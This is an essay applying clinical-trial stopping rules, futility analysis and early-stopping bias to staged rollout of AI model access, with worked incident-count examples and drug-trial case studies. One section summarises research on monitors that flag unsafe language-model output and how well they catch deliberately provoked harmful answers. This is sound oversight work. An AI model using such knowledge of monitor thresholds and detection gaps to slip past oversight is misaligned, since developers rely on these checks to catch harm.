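Some trials accept frequent false alarms. The protocol *A safety study of intraoperative radiation therapy following stereotactic body radiation therapy* suspends enrollment if two of the first three patients have a serious complication. Earlier experience suggested a complication rate of 25%, and at that rate this rule would suspend enrollment about 16% of the time. Such a rule makes sense when a suspension lasts a few weeks and a dangerous treatment could kill patients.

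### A stage of 30,000 sessions

The same recipe works for access to a model. Suppose a developer will tolerate one serious incident in 10,000 sessions, regards four in 10,000 as clearly unacceptable, and plans a stage of 30,000 sessions. At the tolerable rate it should expect three incidents. If incidents are independent, the chance of exactly *k* of them when the expected number is λ is

*e*^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!,

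which statisticians call the Poisson distribution. Adding up the chances of eight or more shows what happens if the developer halts access at the eighth incident:

| True rate per 10,000 sessions | Expected incidents | Chance of a halt | Chance of no incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1 | 0.001% | 37% |
| 1 (tolerable) | 3 | 1.2% | 5% |
| 2 | 6 | 26% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 9 | 68% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 12 | 91% | 0.0006% |

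The boundary has a 1.2% chance of wrongly halting a model with the tolerable rate of serious incidents, and a 91% chance of halting one with four times that rate. It has only about a 25% chance of halting a model with twice the tolerable rate.

The table also gives a reason to make harm easier to establish than benefit. If the developer required a p-value below 0.001 before halting, as the Haybittle–Peto rule does for benefit, it would have to wait for the eleventh incident. It would then have only a 65% chance of halting if incidents occurred at four times the tolerable rate.

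The developer can check the count after every session without adding to the 1.2%, because a count of incidents can only rise, whereas *z* can cross a threshold and later fall back. If the count reaches eight during the stage, it will still be at least eight at the end. Checking continuously therefore halts the same stages that a single check at the end would fail, but sooner. At four times the tolerable rate, the eighth incident occurs on average after about 20,000 sessions.

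The chance of a false halt grows with the number of stages. A model that stays at the tolerable rate for ten stages of 30,000 sessions, with the count reset to zero each time, has an 11% chance of at least one false halt. Carrying the count forward without raising the boundary would be worse, because any model with a rate above zero eventually reaches eight incidents. A model at the tolerable rate would reach eight after 80,000 sessions on average.

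### How much a clean record proves

The best possible result for a stage is no incidents. The p-value is then the chance that a model with exactly the tolerable rate, one incident per 10,000 sessions, would also have had none. After *n* sessions this is *e*^(−*n*/10,000). At 30,000 sessions it is 0.0498, just below the 5% level, and it takes about 69,000 sessions to fall below 0.001.

Under Haybittle–Peto, a stage of 30,000 sessions can therefore never justify widening access early, even if no incidents occur. The developer has to wait for the planned end, and can widen access then only if there have still been no incidents. With one to seven incidents, it has grounds neither to widen nor to halt, so it leaves access unchanged.

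This standard is hard to meet even for a good model. A model with a third of the tolerable incident rate has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 sessions without an incident, and only a 10% chance of getting through 69,000. The standard becomes much weaker if the developer restarts the count after each incident, as it will be tempted to do, and widens access after 30,000 clean sessions in a row. A model at the tolerable rate has a 5% chance of such a run on each attempt, so it would have a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

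### MaxSPRT

A fixed boundary of eight incidents responds slowly to an early burst. If incidents occurred at the tolerable rate, fewer than one stage in 3,000 would have four in its first 3,000 sessions, yet the developer would not stop until four more occurred. The developer needs a boundary that depends on how many sessions have passed.

Researchers who monitor new vaccines and drugs have the same need, because they receive reports continuously and want to act on a bad week. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the original method of this kind, compares two specific rates, such as the normal one and four times normal. The maximised version, MaxSPRT, lets the data choose the second rate. As *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015) sets it out for counts, the researchers compare the number of events so far, *c*, with the number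 expected if the product does no harm, μ. When *c* is larger than μ, the test statistic is

*c* × ln(*c*/μ) − (*c* − μ),

and otherwise it is zero. Before surveillance starts, they fix how long it will last and calculate a critical value that keeps the overall false-positive rate at the chosen level. The first time the statistic exceeds this value, they declare a signal.

If the developer expects three incidents in a stage at the tolerable rate, the critical value at the 5% level is 3.16. If four incidents occur in 8,000 sessions, when 0.8 are expected at the tolerable rate, the test statistic is 4 × ln 5 − 3.2, or 3.24. This exceeds the critical value, so the developer halts. The full boundary follows.

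| Incidents | Halt if they occur within about |
|---|---|
| 1 | 160 sessions |
| 2 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 4,500 |
| 4 | 8,200 |
| 5 | 12,600 |
| 6 | 17,400 |
| 7 | 22,700 |
| 8 | 28,200 |
| 9 | 30,000 |

The faster response raises the chance of a false halt from 1.2% to 5%. The first row is also hard to defend, since few people would withdraw a model over one incident on its first morning. The 2015 paper addresses this by requiring a minimum number of events before a signal.

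MaxSPRT corrects for repeated looks but not for a wrong estimate of the expected number of events. If vaccinated people see doctors more often than others, they will have more recorded illnesses even if the vaccine is harmless. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) therefore combines MaxSPRT with a separate correction for such errors.

### E-processes

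Unlike MaxSPRT, an e-process needs no end date. It is a running score that starts at 1 and rises as evidence of harm accumulates. If the model's true incident rate is at or below the tolerable rate, the score's average is at most 1 whenever the developer stops, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that such measures remain valid under continuous monitoring and whatever the reason for stopping. Unlike alpha spending, an e-process lets the timing of a look depend on the results, so a developer can call a review because an incident has just happened.

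To test for four times the tolerable rate, the developer can use the score

4^*c* × *e*^(−3μ),

where *c* is again the number of incidents and μ the number expected at the tolerable rate. Each incident multiplies the score by four, and each 10,000 sessions divide it by about 20. Three incidents in the first 3,000 sessions bring it to 26, enough to halt. After 30,000 sessions it takes nine incidents.

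Because the guarantee has no time limit, the developer can carry the score from one stage to the next and still keep the chance of a false halt at or below 5% over the model's whole life. But a long clean record makes the score slow to react. After 30,000 sessions without an incident, the score is 0.0001. If the model then suddenly became dangerous, it would take nine incidents to trigger a halt, compared with three starting from a fresh score. Restarting the score whenever the model or its safeguards change is sensible, though each restart adds a new risk of up to 5% of a false halt.

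### Two rollout algorithms

Harm boundaries determine when to halt. Software companies have also used risk limits to decide how many users to add next. Engineers at the ride-hailing company Uber published one such method in 2019. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, combine a continuous test, which raises an alarm if a new feature makes the app worse, with a formula for the size of the next stage. The company fixes the largest loss it will accept, *C*, such as 1,000 lost orders, and the probability *R* with which it will risk exceeding that loss. The data so far give an estimate *m* of the feature's effect on the share of users who place an order, with uncertainty *s*. If *R* is 10%, the total number of users who may have the feature in the next stage is

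*C* / (1.28*s* − *m*).

With *C* at 1,000, no visible effect and an uncertainty of one percentage point, this comes to about 78,000 users. Halving the uncertainty doubles the number. The formula applies only up to half of all users. The company takes the last step, to all users, once it has enough data to detect a fault of a size it chose beforehand.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on real data with an artificial fault of about 5% added. The method exceeded the loss limit in 12% of runs, close to the 10% target, and detected the fault after 44 hours on average. A cautious fixed timetable also exceeded the limit in 12% of runs but took 58 hours. A faster timetable took 52 hours and exceeded the limit in 22% of runs.

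The Uber formula allows the same probability *R* at every stage, so the risk over a whole release can exceed *R*. The budget-based method that Li and colleagues published in 2023 divides a single tolerance among the stages. A company that accepts a 5% chance of exhausting its harm budget over five stages can allow about 1% at each. Before each stage, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget the release has already used. It then solves a quadratic equation to find the largest group it can add while keeping the chance of exhausting the remaining budget within that stage's share of the tolerance. If no group is small enough, it adds nobody. The company can also reserve part of the budget for later stages, which is useful if it expects to change the product during the release.

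Both methods were built for common outcomes, such as whether a user places an order, and they could fail badly with rare ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate the outcome's variability from the data. If the outcome is a serious incident and none has occurred yet, the estimated variability is zero, the uncertainty *s* disappears, and the formula allows an immediate jump to half of all users. The rule of three avoids this error. After 30,000 sessions without an incident, the rate could still be 1 in 10,000, so a developer that wants to expect no more than ten incidents in the next stage should limit it to 100,000 sessions. After 3,000 such sessions, the limit would be 10,000.

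### Monitoring deployed language models

A developer can count only the incidents that are detected. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study monitors that check a language model's output as it is generated and raise an alarm when it seems unsafe. A second model scores the output at each step, and the alarm goes off the first time the score falls below a threshold. The researchers use labelled examples to set the threshold so that the share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm stays below a chosen limit. They compare this design with more elaborate monitors based on e-processes.

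The simple threshold performed well. It raised the alarm about halfway through an incorrect solution on mathematical problems. The e-process monitors caught more of the incorrect solutions, but much later, and one version exceeded its false-alarm limit at the strictest settings. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of statistical method. The monitors caught nearly all of one set of harmful outputs when the scoring model had been trained for the task. They caught fewer than 80% with a general-purpose scoring model, on conversations in which people had deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers.

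These monitors judge single conversations, and a developer can't count their alarms directly toward a boundary of eight incidents. The strictest false-alarm limit that Schirmer and colleagues report is 5%. At that limit, a stage of 30,000 sessions could produce 1,500 false alarms alongside the three real incidents expected at the tolerable rate, and people would have to review every alarm to find those three.

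Some incidents also become visible only after the session is over. Solozobov describes the same problem in card fraud, where banks often learn that a payment was fraudulent days or weeks later, when the customer complains. In a test on about 590,000 transactions, automatic checks detected every simulated change in the kind of incoming payments, but they missed shifts of fraud from some payments to others when the payments themselves looked the same as before. A developer that stops counting incidents on the last day of a stage could likewise record the stage as free of incidents because nobody has reported them yet.

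## Futility: when a stage cannot earn wider access

An access stage may have too few incidents to trigger a halt and still be unlikely to justify wider access. A futility rule ends a trial or access stage that is unlikely to reach its goal by its planned end.

A futile trial may involve no danger. Ellenberg and Shaw's *Early Termination of Clinical Trials for Futility* describes a trial of methotrexate, an anti-inflammatory drug that researchers hoped would prevent heart attacks and strokes. The monitoring board recommended stopping because the drug showed no sign of preventing heart attacks or strokes, or even of reducing inflammation.

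Boards sometimes continue a futile trial to find out whether the treatment does harm. VEST, for example, tested the drug vesnarinone in severe heart failure. *Futility approaches to interim monitoring by data monitoring committees* (DeMets, 2006) reports that by the midpoint, the results had all but ruled out the hoped-for reduction in deaths but had not crossed the harm boundary. The drug improved patients' quality of life, so doctors might still have wanted it if it neither prolonged nor shortened life. The board let the trial continue, and by the end the evidence pointed to more deaths on the higher dose. VEST would not have shown this if the board had stopped it for futility at the midpoint.

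### Conditional power

Conditional power is the probability of meeting the goal by the end, given the data so far and an assumed true rate or effect. Penn State's *Futility Assessment with Conditional Power; Adaptive Designs*, a page from a statistics course, illustrates it with a coin. A researcher who suspects that the coin favours heads plans 500 tosses and needs 272 heads for a significant result. The first 400 tosses produce 200 heads, so the researcher needs 72 more from the last 100. If the true probability of heads is assumed to be, say, 60%, the chance of getting at least 72 is 0.7%, so there is little point in continuing.

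If the researcher assumed 70% instead, the chance would be roughly one in three. But a coin with a 70% chance of heads would almost never give only 200 heads in the first 400 tosses. A high conditional power means little if the data already make its underlying assumption implausible.

For a comparison of two groups, suppose that a fraction *t* of the planned data has given a result of *z*, and that the final result must reach 1.96. Conditional power is then

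Φ((*z*√*t* + θ(1 − *t*) − 1.96) / √(1 − *t*)),

where θ is the *z* that a full trial would give on average if the assumed effect were real. The first term carries forward the evidence so far, and the second adds what the remaining data should contribute.

Ellenberg and Shaw imagine a trial that hopes to raise survival from 25% on drug A to 50% on drug B. At the interim look, B is slightly behind, with about 21% surviving. The chance that the trial will still show a benefit depends on when the look takes place and on what the board assumes about later patients:

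| Assumed survival in later patients (A, B) | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 60% (better than hoped) | 91% | 45% | 5% |
| 25%, 50% (as hoped) | 63% | 17% | under 1% |
| 25%, 25% (no difference) | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 25%, 20% (current trend) | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Boards commonly consider stopping when conditional power falls below 10% to 20%. Such a threshold must specify the effect assumed for the rest of the trial. In a breast-cancer trial whose plan appears in On Biostatistics' *Futility Analysis and Conditional Power* (2021), the same boundary corresponded to a conditional power of 39% if the hoped-for effect was real and 4% if the current trend continued.

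Assuming the hoped-for effect is optimistic when the data already look poor, and assuming the current trend will continue is risky because the trend may be mostly noise. *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) gives the example of a trial designed to detect an effect of 10 units. If the estimate is 5 units at the halfway point, the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.5 to 13.5, which includes both zero and the full effect.

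Predictive power averages conditional power over many possible effects, weighted by their plausibility, so no single effect has to be chosen. The result therefore depends on what seemed plausible beforehand. Halfway through VEST, predictive power was 28% for a statistician who trusted an earlier trial in which vesnarinone had cut deaths by about 60%, and below 0.01% for one who started with no firm view.

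### A stage of 77,500 sessions

The 30,000-session stage in the previous section could justify wider access only if it had no incidents, but a longer stage can allow a few. If the tolerable rate is one serious incident in 10,000 sessions, a developer can plan for about 77,500 sessions and widen access if there are at most three incidents. A model at exactly the tolerable rate would pass only 5% of the time. A model with a third of that rate would pass 74% of the time, compared with 37% in the shorter stage.

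Suppose that three incidents have occurred by the halfway point, after 38,750 sessions. The stage can now pass only if the second half has none. At a third of the tolerable rate, the second half would have 1.29 incidents on average, so the chance of none is *e*^(−1.29), or about 27%. If the current trend continues, it would have three on average, and the chance is *e*^(−3), or about 5%. The same calculation gives the conditional power for other counts:

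| Incidents by halfway | A third of the tolerable rate | Current trend | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 100% | 46% |
| 1 | 86% | 92% | 26% |
| 2 | 63% | 41% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 5% | 2% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a 20% threshold, three incidents would make the stage futile if incidents continued at the current rate, but not if they occurred at the rate the developer hoped for. Predictive power favours stopping, because it is only (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, if every incident rate seemed equally likely at the start.

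The three incidents are slightly fewer than the 3.9 that a model at the tolerable rate would have had on average by then, so they are not a sign of danger or a reason to halt access. But the developer probably won't be able to show by the end of the stage that the rate is low enough to widen access.

### Binding and non-binding rules

Under a non-binding futility rule, the monitoring board may continue a trial that meets the stopping criterion, and the false-positive rate still stays within its limit. Under a binding rule, the board must stop the trial. Researchers can then make the final test easier to pass, because the rule stops some trials that would otherwise have become false positives.

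For example, suppose the 77,500-session stage has a binding rule that ends it if two or more incidents occur in the first half. If the true incident rate equals the tolerable rate, the rule cuts the chance of wrongly widening access from 5% to 3%. The developer can then raise the final limit from three incidents to four, which brings the chance back to 5%. But the higher limit is justified only if the developer follows the rule. If it always ignored the rule, the chance would be 11.5%.

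According to the FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), the agency will probably treat a trial that continues past a binding futility rule as having failed to show that the drug works, whatever the final result. Non-binding rules do not raise the false-positive rate, and the agency says they are often appropriate. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an international draft issued for comment, generally recommends them because a board deciding whether to continue may need to consider side effects and other outcomes that no formula includes.

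The binding rule also hurts the developer in the example. Even a model with a third of the tolerable incident rate has a 37% chance of two or more incidents in the first half, so the rule lowers its chance of passing from 74% to 61%. A non-binding rule that suggests stopping at three incidents in the first half lowers that chance only to 71% if the developer always follows it. If the developer sometimes ignores it, the chance of wrongly widening access still stays at or below 5%. A futility rule for access should therefore be non-binding, while the limit of three incidents for the whole stage must stay fixed.

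### ACTIV-4b: too few events

COVID-19 patients in hospital often developed blood clots, so the ACTIV-4b trial tested whether anti-clotting drugs would help people who were ill at home. It compared aspirin and two doses of apixaban with a placebo. According to the European Academy of Neurology's summary, *Effect of Antithrombotic Therapy on Clinical Outcomes*, the trial planned to enrol 7,000 patients and had enrolled 657 when its monitoring board recommended stopping in June 2021.

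The researchers had expected 6% to 8% of the placebo group to die, have a clot or suffer another of the listed complications within 45 days, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital, where the trial's leaders worked. At a rate of 7%, about 39 of the 558 patients who started treatment would have had such an event if the drugs had no effect. Ellenberg and Shaw reported three. With so few events, even the full trial could not have shown a benefit.

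The trial provided almost no evidence on whether the drugs prevent clots. *Effect of antiplatelet therapy after COVID-19 diagnosis*, a later review of several trials, left it out of the calculations for lack of information. But the trial did show that the overall event rate was low. Three events in 558 patients are incompatible, at the 95% level, with a rate above about 1.4%. Patients at such low risk had little to gain from drugs that cause bleeding, and the trial's leaders presented the result as good news.

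A developer whose stage has very few incidents may also want to announce good news, but it can do so only if the stage had enough sessions. The 558 patients were enough to rule out a complication rate of 6%, but 558 sessions would be far too few to show that the incident rate was below a tolerable one in 10,000.

### Aducanumab: a disputed stop

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, tested it in two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with 3,285 patients in all. The plan called for a futility analysis once about half the patients in each trial had reached week 78. Statisticians would calculate each trial's conditional power by assuming that its remaining patients would show the average effect of both trials combined. Biogen could stop a trial if its conditional power was below 20%.

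At that analysis, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than the placebo group in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. The two effects nearly cancelled out when combined. Conditional power was 12% for EMERGE and 0% for ENGAGE, and in March 2019 Biogen announced it was stopping both trials.

With the data that had arrived in the meantime, the advantage in EMERGE had grown to 22% and the disadvantage in ENGAGE had shrunk to 2%. The FDA asked for conditional power based on each trial's own trend. It stayed at 0% for ENGAGE but rose to 59% for EMERGE. Gallo and Roychoudhury point out that a figure above 50% on this basis almost always means that the trial will succeed if its trend continues.

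The plan assumed that the drug would work equally well in both trials and throughout each. But Biogen had changed the dosing partway through so that more patients could reach the high dose, and the change affected more patients in EMERGE. Gallo and Roychoudhury calculate that in a typical trial of an effective drug, a 20% threshold applied halfway through, based on the trial's own trend, would wrongly signal futility 9.2% of the time. Pooling two such trials halves the risk to 4.6%. If the drug works in only one of them, however, pooling raises the risk for that trial to 17%.

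Gallo and Roychoudhury think the gap between the trials could have justified continuing, at least until a later look. That seems right, and the rule allowed it, since the 20% threshold was a guideline. But the 59% is suspect too, because it was calculated after everyone knew which trial looked better, and the method ignores the other trial's failure. The advantage was also small. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports 1.35 points of decline against 1.74 on an 18-point scale.

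The dispute was never settled. In 2020 the FDA's outside advisers warned that the EMERGE result might not be real (Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*), and ten of the eleven voted against the drug (*Conventional Versus New Treatment*). The agency approved it in 2021 over the objections of its own statisticians (Endpoints News' *'Biased and misleading'*). Biogen dropped the drug in January 2024 but denied any concern about its safety or efficacy (Alzheimer Europe's *Biogen discontinues development and sales of aducanumab for AD*, 2024). The company cited the time and money that a confirmatory trial would take. Two completed trials might have given a clearer answer years earlier.

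A developer could repeat the mistake by pooling incidents from two groups of partners who use a model very differently. It could also repeat the second calculation by choosing the assumption after seeing the data. With three incidents at the halfway point, it could use the 27% figure to justify continuing or the 5% figure to justify stopping. The plan should state which assumption the decision will be based on.

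### Three kinds of futility in a rollout

A stage may have too few sessions. Suppose partners use the model less than expected, and a stage planned for 77,500 sessions is on course for only 12,000. Even with no incidents, the true rate could be 2.5 times the tolerable one, so no result can justify wider access. The developer can see this from the session count alone.

The remedy is a longer stage or more use by the partners already admitted, but the reason for the change matters. Researchers can often enlarge a trial because events are rarer than expected, as one breast-cancer trial did when it went from 340 patients to 510. The total number of events across both groups does not show which treatment is ahead, so the change has little effect on the false-positive rate. An access stage usually has no control group, so its incident count is the result itself. The FDA treats any look at the data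 from a single-group trial as equivalent to a comparison between groups. A developer may therefore lengthen a stage because sessions are scarce, but not because of the number of incidents, unless the plan already allowed for that.

Other stages have plenty of data, but the safeguard is unlikely to reach the required performance. Suppose that in the earlier comparison of two safeguards, both have let through the same share of harmful answers by the third of five looks, so *z* is 0 and *t* is 0.6. If the new safeguard cuts the rate from 2.4% to 2.0%, as the developer hopes, θ is 4.3 and conditional power is still about 35%. But with an improvement of that size, *z* would average about 3.3 by now, and the chance of its being 0 or less is under one in 2,000. A cut to 2.2% is more believable and gives a conditional power of 4%. The developer should stop the comparison and redesign the safeguard,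 which will then need its own stage.

The data may also be too poor to support a decision, for example if logs are missing or reviewers disagree about what counts as serious. LUME-Lung 2, a lung-cancer trial, stopped for futility after conditional power was calculated at about 10% from the treating doctors' judgments of whether the cancer had progressed. The final analysis used a central committee's judgments and longer follow-up, and found a significant benefit. The incident stage is just as sensitive to reviewers' judgments. If they decide that one of the three incidents at the halfway point was not serious, conditional power at a third of the tolerable rate rises from 27% to 63%.

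More sessions help if the gaps in the record are random, but not if they fall where misuse is most likely, for instance because one partner does not share its logs.

### Hold, redesign or withdraw

When a drug trial stops for futility, patients usually stop taking the drug because there is no sign that it helps them. Users of an AI model, however, may benefit from it even if the stage cannot justify admitting more people. So when a stage is too small or a safeguard falls short, the natural response is to hold access at its current level while the developer redesigns the stage or the safeguard.

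Holding access at its current level is safe only while the harm boundary works, and undetected incidents cannot trigger a halt. Poor data can therefore justify withdrawing access even when no harm has been found, at least for the users or uses that nobody can monitor. The developer could restore access once the logs are reliable.

A developer may also have reasons to keep collecting data after wider access has become unlikely. Ellenberg and Shaw advise against futility stops in trials of treatments that are already in wide use, where a vague negative result would not change what doctors do. The Women's Health Initiative continued its trial of hormone therapy long after the lack of benefit was clear, and eventually stopped it because of harm. A developer whose model already has many users likewise needs to know the model's incident rate, even if it will never widen access.

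Stopping a stage for futility must never count as evidence of safety. A developer could truthfully report of many unsafe models that it ended the stage early, saw few incidents and never reached the harm boundary. In the 30,000-session stage, a model with twice the tolerable incident rate usually doesn't reach the harm boundary of eight incidents. If inconclusive stages counted as passes, most such models would reach more users. Developers would also have an incentive to run smaller stages and keep worse logs, because both would improve their chances of passing.

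### Extending a stage until it passes

A developer can object that futility is always temporary. If a stage fails at 77,500 sessions with four incidents, the developer can extend it to 91,500, where four would be few enough to pass a single test at the 5% level. If a fifth occurs, the developer can extend it to about 105,000. The objection has some force, because the extra sessions are real evidence and the earlier incidents still count.

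Each extension adds another look at the data, which raises the chance of wrongly widening access. For a model at exactly the tolerable rate, five such extensions, ending at about 144,000 sessions, raise that chance from 5% to just over 10%. For a clearly dangerous model, at twice the tolerable rate, it stays below one in 1,000 through all five extensions, so repeated extension mostly lets through borderline models.

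Fixing the maximum length in advance solves the statistical problem and still allows extensions. The E20 draft asks researchers who may enlarge a trial to set its minimum size, its maximum size and the rule for choosing between them beforehand. A developer could plan to widen access after 77,500 sessions if there have been at most two incidents. Otherwise, the stage would continue to 155,000 sessions, and the developer would widen access if there had been at most eight incidents in total. At the tolerable rate, the chance of passing at either point is below 5%. A model with a third of that rate passes about 92% of the time, compared with 74% in the original stage.

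Allowing a second chance lowers the first limit from three incidents to two, and the existing users may have to live with the model for twice as long before anyone else gets it. At the tolerable rate, the extra 77,500 sessions would bring nearly eight additional serious incidents. A longer stage can also pass with a higher incident rate, since eight incidents in 155,000 sessions is about a third more per session than three in 77,500.

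The stage ends at 155,000 sessions, and a model with nine incidents has not earned wider access. The developer may try again with a better safeguard. But the maximum has no effect if any small update allows a new stage and a fresh count, so the plan must also define how large a change must be before a new stage can begin.

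## Early-stopping bias

A stopping rule limits how often chance leads to a wrong decision, but it doesn't ensure that the result at the moment of stopping is accurate. Early-stopping bias is the tendency of results that trigger a stop to look more extreme than the truth. In the CHARM trials, for example, candesartan's apparent reduction in deaths shrank from 24% to 9% by the planned end.

### How the bias arises

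An estimate from part of the data combines the true effect with a chance error. The estimate is more likely to cross the stopping threshold when the error points the same way as the effect, so trials that stop early overestimate the effect more often than they underestimate it. More data would usually bring the estimate closer to the true effect, but a stopped trial doesn't collect any.

The earlier comparison of two safeguards under the Haybittle–Peto rule shows how large this bias can be. Suppose the old safeguard lets through 2.4% harmful answers and the new one 2.0%, a true improvement of 0.4 percentage points. At the first look, after 10,000 sessions on each, the developer may widen access only if the measured improvement is nearly 0.7 points, so stopping there means overstating the improvement by at least about 70%. The developer has about a 9% chance of stopping at this look, and when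 it does, the measured improvement averages 0.78 points, almost twice the true value. By the third look the threshold has fallen to 0.39 points, so an accurate measurement of the improvement would be enough to stop.

### Conditional and overall bias

The size of the bias depends on which trials are averaged. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes conditional from unconditional bias. Conditional bias is the average error among trials that ended in a particular way, such as stopping at the first look. Unconditional, or overall, bias is the average error across all trials run under the same rule, including those that never stopped early.

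Senn (2012), in *On the (ir)relevance of stopping rules in meta-analysis*, gives an example simple enough to check by hand. The true effect is 1, the standard error of a complete trial is also 1, and the researchers look once, halfway through, at an unadjusted one-sided 5% level. About 17% of the trials stop early, and their estimates average 3.09. The other 83% average 0.78, which is too low, because the trials with the luckiest first halves have already left the group. The plain average of all the trials is 1.17. A completed trial has twice as much data as a stopped one, however, and if each counts in proportion to its data the average is

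(17 × 3.09 + 2 × 83 × 0.78) / (17 + 2 × 83) ≈ 1,

which is the true effect.

Senn's imaginary trials are far too small for the effect they are meant to detect, which makes the conditional bias huge. In a 2026 episode of their podcast *In the Interim*, the statisticians Scott Berry and Kert Viele work through a more realistic design, with a 90% chance of detecting a true effect of 1 and O'Brien–Fleming looks after 50% and 75% of the data.

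| Trials included in the average | Average estimate (truth = 1) |
|---|---|
| No interim looks: all trials | 1.00 |
| No interim looks: successful trials | 1.06 |
| No interim looks: trials with a p-value below 0.0001 | 1.34 |
| With interim looks: all trials | 1.07 |
| With interim looks: successful trials | 1.15 |
| With interim looks: trials that stopped halfway | 1.5 |
| With interim looks: trials that succeeded only at the end | 0.87 |

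The overall bias is 7%, but the trials that stopped halfway exaggerate the effect by 50%. The third row shows that anyone who picks out very strong results will find exaggerated ones, even among trials that nobody could have stopped early.

Walter, Guyatt and colleagues (2019), in *Randomised trials with provision for early stopping for benefit (or harm)*, derived formulas for overall and conditional bias. They found that the overall bias is usually less than 10% of the true benefit. The conditional bias is most worrying when a trial stops early despite being unlikely to.

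Overall bias is the natural measure for someone who will see every trial run under a rule, such as a regulator judging a design. A developer at the end of an access stage has only that stage and knows how it ended, so the relevant measure is conditional bias.

### The trials that stopped

*Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005) covers 143 trials that researchers had stopped because the treatment seemed to work. On average, the trials had enrolled 63% of the planned patients. The median trial stopped after 66 patients had the outcome that prompted the stop, such as a death or a heart attack. The median relative risk (the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group) was 0.53, so a typical stopped trial reported that the treatment nearly halved the risk, which few treatments do.

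The trials with the fewest events reported the largest effects. None of those with more than 195 events found a relative risk below 0.50. In one trial with few events, researchers hoped the beta-blocker bisoprolol would halve the risk of heart attack or cardiac death in patients having surgery on their blood vessels. They stopped after enrolling 112 of a planned 266 patients, with a relative risk of 0.09. They had followed an accepted rule, since the result had crossed an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. A later trial of beta-blockers in 496 such patients found no significant effect.

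These figures suggest a bias but can't measure it. Trials of unusually good treatments are also more likely to stop early, so some of the large effects may have been real. To separate chance from the treatments' real effects, researchers needed results from other trials of the same treatments.

### Stopped trials against completed ones

Several of the same researchers later made that comparison in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010). They matched 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 that had not, across 63 research questions. Without seeing the results, reviewers decided which trials were similar enough to compare.

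For each question, the researchers divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by the combined relative risk in the completed trials. A ratio of 1 would mean that both groups showed the same effect, and a ratio below 1 that the stopped trials showed more benefit. The average ratio was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.77. At that ratio, if the completed trials showed that a treatment cut risk by 20%, the stopped trials would show a cut of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

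The gap depended heavily on how many events the stopped trial had recorded:

| Events in the stopped trial | Ratio of relative risks |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 |
| More than 500 | 0.88 |

A comparison of two safeguards can reach 500 events quickly, because at the rates above it would record about 440 harmful answers by its first look. A stage that counts serious incidents will never get near 500, because it halts at the eighth.

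Bassler and colleagues also tested whether having a formal stopping rule reduced the gap. Of the 91 trials stopped early, 69 had set a rule beforehand. The gap was smaller in those trials when the researchers considered that factor alone (p = 0.02), but the difference was no longer significant once they adjusted for the number of events (p = 0.24). They concluded that the gap did not depend on having a rule.

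That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. The adjusted estimate still showed less exaggeration in trials with rules, by enough to move a ratio of 0.71 to about 0.76, though the confidence interval was wide. Adjusting for events may also hide part of a rule's effect, because a strict early threshold requires more events before a trial can stop. But the main point holds, because most of these trials had rules and their results were still exaggerated. The mechanism predicts this, since a rule controls how often chance carries a result over the boundary, not how far the result is from the truth when it crosses.

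### The critics' case

Four groups of statisticians and trialists wrote to the journal to object. Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) argued that the comparison of stopped and completed trials rested on a logical error, because a trial's own results, rather than chance, determined which group it was in. They compared this to waiting to see which patients in a trial do well, assigning those patients to the new treatment after the fact, and then announcing that the treatment works.

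In Senn's example, every trial tests a treatment with a true effect of 1, yet the stopped trials average 3.09 and the completed ones 0.78. Someone who used the completed trials as the standard would conclude that stopping had quadrupled the estimated effect, when it had tripled it. Berry and Viele add that Bassler and colleagues found 22 stopped trials among the candidates for comparison and moved them to the stopped group. As a result, a trial that stopped early because it strongly confirmed an earlier result could not count as confirming it.

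Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes objected to the word "bias". They wrote that bias is a property of a procedure, and that it makes no sense to apply the term to a subset of results chosen for being high. Averaged over everything the procedure can produce, estimates from trials with stopping rules are very nearly right. They accepted that implausibly large effects are a problem, but said these can occur in any trial, whatever its size and whether or not it stops early. They advised researchers to shrink such estimates towards more plausible values. Leaving stopped trials out of a combined analysis would create a bias, because the estimates from the remaining trials are on average too low.

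The statisticians Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn had simulated the problem a year before the exchange. Asikanius, Wolbers and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features*, report their finding that stopped trials can exaggerate effects substantially, but usually not much more than comparable positive trials of fixed size. Freidlin and Korn concluded that, with a well-designed rule, stopping after at least half the planned information has a negligible effect on the estimate. This is compatible with the 50% exaggeration in Berry and Viele's example, because the fair comparison there is with completed trials that had equally striking results, which also exaggerate.

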